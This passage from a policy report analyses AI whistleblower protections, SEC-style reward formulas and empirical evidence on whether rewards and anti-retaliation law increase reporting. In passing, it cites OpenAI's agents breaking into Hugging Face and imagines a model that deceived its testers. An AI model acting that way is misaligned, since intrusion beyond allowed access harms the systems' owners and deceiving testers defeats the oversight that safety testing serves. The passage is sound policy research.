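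Reinstatement may also not fully restore the job, since a returning engineer could get the same title and salary but be left out of sensitive meetings by colleagues. OpenAI has said it needs a high degree of trust, and a company would make that kind of argument against reinstating someone at all. If a judge accepts it, the court may instead order payment for future lost earnings, which requires guessing how long the engineer would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth.

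Harm to future job prospects is the hardest to repair. Few companies train frontier models, and any recruiter can find OpenAI's public statement that Korbak, Wang and Balesni violated its policies on sensitive information. California prohibits companies from misrepresenting facts to keep a former employee from getting work, and allows triple damages for violations. It also prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because they reported lawbreaking in an earlier job. But applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, and a recruiter can choose someone less controversial without leaving evidence.

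## Testing whether protection and payment produce more reports

Back pay and reinstatement come after someone has reported. Lawmakers also need to know whether the promise of them persuades people who would otherwise keep quiet, and whether a cash reward would persuade more people. SB 53's protections have been in force for only eleven months, too short a time to judge them, so the evidence comes from older schemes, mostly in finance and health care.

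### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowers to advise on a possible AI whistleblower office, a government body that would take tips from across the industry and protect or reward the people who send them.

The researchers drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries and are mostly American. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. They filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the steps the person took. Many results are ranges because the sources were sometimes unclear. The lower figure counts only the clear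 cases, and the upper figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| Finding | Cases out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | 26 or more | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | 10 or more | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 8 | 27% |
| Used a legal process that could have paid them | 4 | 13% |
| Sought anonymity | 4 known | 13% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 13 to 25 | 43–83% |
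| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 12 to 25 | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 6 to 9 | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 13 to 17 | 43–57% |

Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent ended by telling an outsider.

The figure for moral motives is surprisingly high, and whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at the incentives of colleagues who stayed silent, though press profiles probably can't remove the bias fully. But Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello found similar motives in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). They interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against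 drug companies under a law that offered them a share of the money, and the main reasons these people gave were integrity, justice and altruism.

The figure for financial motives is easy to misread because only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them, so most of the others may not have had a reward in mind.

### What the 30 cases cannot show

The sample includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it leaves out those who stayed silent and those who reported but were ignored. At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation and reported anyway, but we can't estimate from this sample how many others stayed silent out of fear, or how many of those would have reported under a better law.

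Some of the counts are distorted because they use lists of notable whistleblowers. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom appear on these lists because journalists can write a better story about a named person, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in their data were insiders, compared with 62 percent in the SEC figures they also cite.

The sample is also small. Even if it had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 37 to 75 percent.

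The study makes ten recommendations. The office should pay whistleblowers a large percentage of each fine, and the fines should be high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should ban retaliation, and the government should offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. People should be able to send tips anonymously, and the office should secure its computers so that nobody can steal their names. The office needs enough staff to process the tips, and publicity and training so that employees know it exists. To earn their trust, it should show that it is effective, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders. It could also advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

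The 30 cases support some of these recommendations better than others. They show that retaliation is a real danger for people who report, which is a good reason to ban it whether or not the ban produces more reports. They provide very little evidence about paying whistleblowers a percentage of fines. Beri and Baker base that recommendation on economic theory, the SEC's record and Niklas Wallmeier's review of laboratory experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. The advice service seems particularly suitable for AI, where an engineer may not know whether an odd test result breaches a company's safety framework.

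### How the SEC pays for information

Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act. To qualify, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and if several people qualify, they share it. The award comes from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions, so defrauded investors do not pay for it.

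Suppose an AI company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and an engineer gives the SEC proof that it does not. The SEC orders the company to pay $20 million and collects $15 million. The award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, or $1.5 million to $4.5 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the rules presume that the whistleblower gets 30 percent if this is unlikely to exceed $5 million. The engineer would probably receive $4.5 million, as long as they took no part in the deception, reported it promptly and did not interfere with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC could still pay less if the engineer gave it only limited help.

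The engineer would receive an award only if the SEC collected money. In one case from fiscal year 2025, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved staff a lot of time, but the SEC paid nothing because it had collected no money when it issued its final order.

Some awards are far larger. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower who helped show that a company had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Because awards are capped at 30 percent of sanctions, this implies sanctions of at least $167 million.

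The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 30, 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). It made 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. Payments were much higher in fiscal 2023 and 2024, at about $600 million and $255 million respectively, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

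Most whistleblowers who win an award receive far less than $50 million. Whistleblower Network News calculated that nearly 90 percent of the first $88 million the SEC awarded in fiscal 2026 went to three people, while 14 others received less than $500,000 each.

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, up 8 percent from 24,980 the year before. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Without them, the number rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000.

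Whistleblower advocates warn that people will stop reporting if the SEC pays less. Tips from everyone else rose in a year when total awards fell by three quarters. That doesn't fit the prediction, but it doesn't refute it, because potential whistleblowers may take years to notice that awards have shrunk, and there may have been more fraud to report.

### Why the formula fails when fines are small

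SB 53 does not pay people for reporting, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not either. The SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California copied the SEC's formula into SB 53, an employee who exposed a single violation would therefore receive nothing, even if a court imposed the maximum.

California could drop that threshold. The award for exposing a violation that drew the maximum fine would then be $100,000 to $300,000. The engineer in the earlier compensation example, who lost their job and unvested shares, could be as much as $1.86 million worse off. The largest award would cover 16 percent of that loss. For a 30 percent award to cover all of it, the fine would have to be $6.2 million. The engineer might recover some of the loss through a retaliation claim, but neither that nor the award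 is certain. If the engineer thought a report had a one in four chance of leading to the maximum fine, the largest award would be worth $75,000 on average.

The table applies the SEC's percentages to other fines.

| Law or proposal | Fine | Award at 10 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| SB 53 before amendment, one violation at the original maximum | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million |
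| Great American AI Act draft, ten days at the maximum | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, developer of general-purpose models with €10 billion in turnover, at the maximum | €300 million | €30 million to €90 million |

Higher fines would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine from which to pay a 30 percent award. The formula would also pay nothing to an engineer whose warning persuades a company to stop a test before it breaks any rule, even though preventing a violation is more valuable than exposing one that ends in a penalty.

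A fixed award is one alternative, but Beri and Baker warn against paying more than the fine. If a $1 million fine led to a $2 million award, a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. A large developer would be unlikely to risk a scandal for $1 million, though a small one might. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by paying only for losses the employee can prove, such as lost salary and shares, up to a limit. They could fund the awards by charging large frontier developers, since SB 53's fines may be too small and irregular to cover them.

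Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive more than 10 to 30 percent of the fines unless the fines are large enough. They draw on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, who finds that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with the personal harm the whistleblower risks by reporting it. Both are likely to be high at a frontier developer. But they advise introducing rewards gradually, because companies might use a very generous scheme as an excuse to resist audits.

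### Studies that estimate an effect

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee used differences between state laws to estimate the effect of the SEC programme. Some states have False Claims Acts, which pay people who expose fraud against the state. Companies partly owned by those states' pension funds already faced the risk that an employee would claim a reward for exposing false accounts. Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies than for others, so Berger and Lee compared the two groups before and after 2010. They estimated that the law reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the companies newly facing this risk, relative to the rest.

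This result is the most useful for lawmakers because it measures wrongdoing and not just reports. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe fraud that stays hidden. Pension funds also choose which shares to buy, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and new protection against retaliation together, so the estimate cannot separate their effects.

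Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) examines how companies behave after employees file complaints with the federal government under Sarbanes-Oxley. Compared with similar companies, those that faced complaints became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the effect lasted for at least two years. However, a company in trouble may also replace its managers or attract the attention of auditors, and either could improve its conduct even without a complaint. The study also doesn't test ways to get employees to complain.

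Laboratory experiments can answer that more directly, because researchers decide at random who is offered a reward. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants act as employees who could report a manager's lawbreaking. Rewards made them significantly more likely to report. The prospect of being judged by the public encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm the lawbreaking caused, but discouraged it when the public was less aware of the harm.

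That second finding matters for AI because the public may not see a danger until it causes an accident. Someone who reports that an unreleased model deceived its testers may expect to be called an alarmist, whereas an engineer who reports a fraud can expect some sympathy from its victims. Participants in the experiment played for modest sums and had no careers to lose, so it is better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size.

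There is less evidence on protection by itself. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more complaints about workplace safety when states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. A few hundred dollars a week would not mean much to a well-paid AI researcher, but a court order that kept their salary and shares coming during a lawsuit might similarly lead to more reports.

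The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where they can often collect a reward, than in other industries. None of the studies covers dangers that break no law. They make it likely that offering rewards and reducing the harm employees suffer for reporting would bring more reports of broken safety commitments at AI companies, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many more.

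### False reports

The most common objection to payment is that it encourages people to make things up. The SEC does receive many useless tips. It barred five people from the programme in fiscal 2025, but it can bar only people who have filed at least three frivolous claims for awards, so the rule does little to stop someone from sending thousands of tips.

Beri and Baker answer that false reports matter only if they succeed, because a company that expects to be fined whatever it does has no reason to obey the law. They are right about fines, but even a failed report takes staff time to review. They cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At 27,000 tips a year, that means 540 to 900 tips per person. An AI office would receive far fewer, but a specialist might need to spend weeks on one disputed test result.

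*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies lawsuits under the federal False Claims Act. When financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and the share that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement also rose. This offers some reassurance, because those shares should have fallen if money had mainly attracted baseless claims.

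Protection can encourage false reports too. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), in which an employee with a poor record could use a report to avoid dismissal. Protection increased both true and false reports, and the false ones made participants who played prosecutors less willing to investigate. The problem was worse when the law protected any employee who believed wrongdoing had occurred than when it required facts to support the report.

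SB 53 and the federal bill fall between those two standards because they require an employee's belief to be reasonable. Lawmakers should probably not demand more, since few employees can see all the evidence. They could instead give the office enough staff to check reports quickly, so that one employee's false claim does not make officials doubt the next person.

### Waiting for a bigger award

An employee who gets a share of the fine might wait for the violation to grow. The Great American AI Act draft sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day, so each day the employee waits could add $100,000 to $300,000 to an award calculated at the SEC's rate of 10 to 30 percent.

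The SEC discourages this by cutting awards when people delay unreasonably. It cut eight awards for this reason in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. The increase may mean that more people waited, or that the SEC became stricter. A delay doesn't prove greed, since people also wait because they are afraid or unsure of what they have seen.

At least two thirds of the whistleblowers in the 30-case study first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But few of them could have earned an award, so this does not show how people behave when waiting could increase their award. A year would also be far too long for many AI dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after their first known message board. An AI law could remove most of the incentive to wait by excluding from the award calculation any part of a fine that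 built up after the employee could reasonably have reported.

### Going around the company

Employers also worry that staff will skip internal channels and go straight to the government in hope of an award. The SEC tries to prevent this by allowing a higher award percentage for whistleblowers who take part in their company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025, it reduced no awards for interference with such a system. This is weak evidence that staff use internal channels, because the rule on reductions covers people who undermine an internal system, not those who never use it.

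The interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues are more informative. Of the 22 people who had worked for the drug companies, 18 had first tried to solve the problem internally, although a reward was available for going to court. The sample is small and comes from successful cases, but it suggests that many employees go to their company first even when a reward is available.

Money might also "crowd out" conscience, because someone who would have reported out of duty may feel that a reward makes the act look mercenary. Butler and colleagues found no substantial crowding-out effect. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's review found conflicting results. A scheme could let people decline the award or name a charity to receive it, at no extra cost to the government.

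### Measures for an AI scheme

Fines are an imperfect measure of a whistleblower office because they also depend on how willing the government is to punish companies. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the SEC had reported about $2.7 billion the year before, excluding one old Ponzi-scheme case and sums paid in other proceedings. This drop does not mean that whistleblowers became 60 percent less useful. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that the number of cases and the amounts of money are not the most telling measures.

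The number of tips an agency reports depends on what it counts as a tip. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, of which 27,000 were whistleblower tips. An AI office should therefore publish its definition and count each person once.

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who know whom to tell and would feel safe doing so | Whether people are willing to use the scheme | People may not do what they say in a survey |
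| Number of people reporting per 1,000 eligible staff | How much people use it | The number may fall because companies have become safer |
| Share of reports that investigators confirm | The quality of the reports and of the checking | An office can raise the share by ignoring difficult cases |
| Days from report to first action | Whether the office works fast enough | A quick acknowledgement may count as action |
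| Share of serious problems known to staff that somebody reported | How often employees speak up when it matters | Problems that stay secret are missing |
| Whistleblowers' jobs and pay two years later, compared with similar colleagues | Whether protection against retaliation works | With few cases, published figures could identify people |

The fifth measure, the share of incidents known to employees that they reported, comes closest to what a lawmaker wants to know. After every serious incident, however it came to light, investigators would ask which employees had known about it and whether anyone had told a person able to act. If staff had known about eight of ten incidents and reported three of those eight, the rate would be three in eight. Investigators would also learn why the other five went unreported. Employees would need a promise that the company could not punish them for their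 answers.

A low number of reports is ambiguous by itself, including in the annual summaries that California's attorney general must produce from 2027. If one company has 20 serious problems and its staff report a tenth of them, while another has two and its staff report both, each company produces two reports. The number may also be low because staff solve problems internally or don't know that the law covers them. If the law deters misconduct, as Berger and Lee found for accounting fraud, a successful scheme could eventually receive fewer reports than a mediocre one.

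Counts this small also vary by chance. An office that receives an average of four independent reports a year would get two or fewer in about one year in four, even if nothing had changed.

Some wrongdoing may produce no reports under any law. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to check whether countries comply with rules on AI. They describe these programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Whether staff report a power grab inside a company depends on the same factors, so a lack of reports should not reassure anyone that none is under way.

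Lawmakers could learn more by planning the evaluation before a law takes effect. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, a government office could survey staff at frontier developers about their willingness to report, once before the law took effect and again a year later. It could perhaps use questions from the survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University. Safety researchers in California already have SB 53's protection, so they would gain less from the federal law than researchers in states without a similar law. If willingness to report rose more among researchers in those other states, that would be some evidence that the federal law caused the increase.
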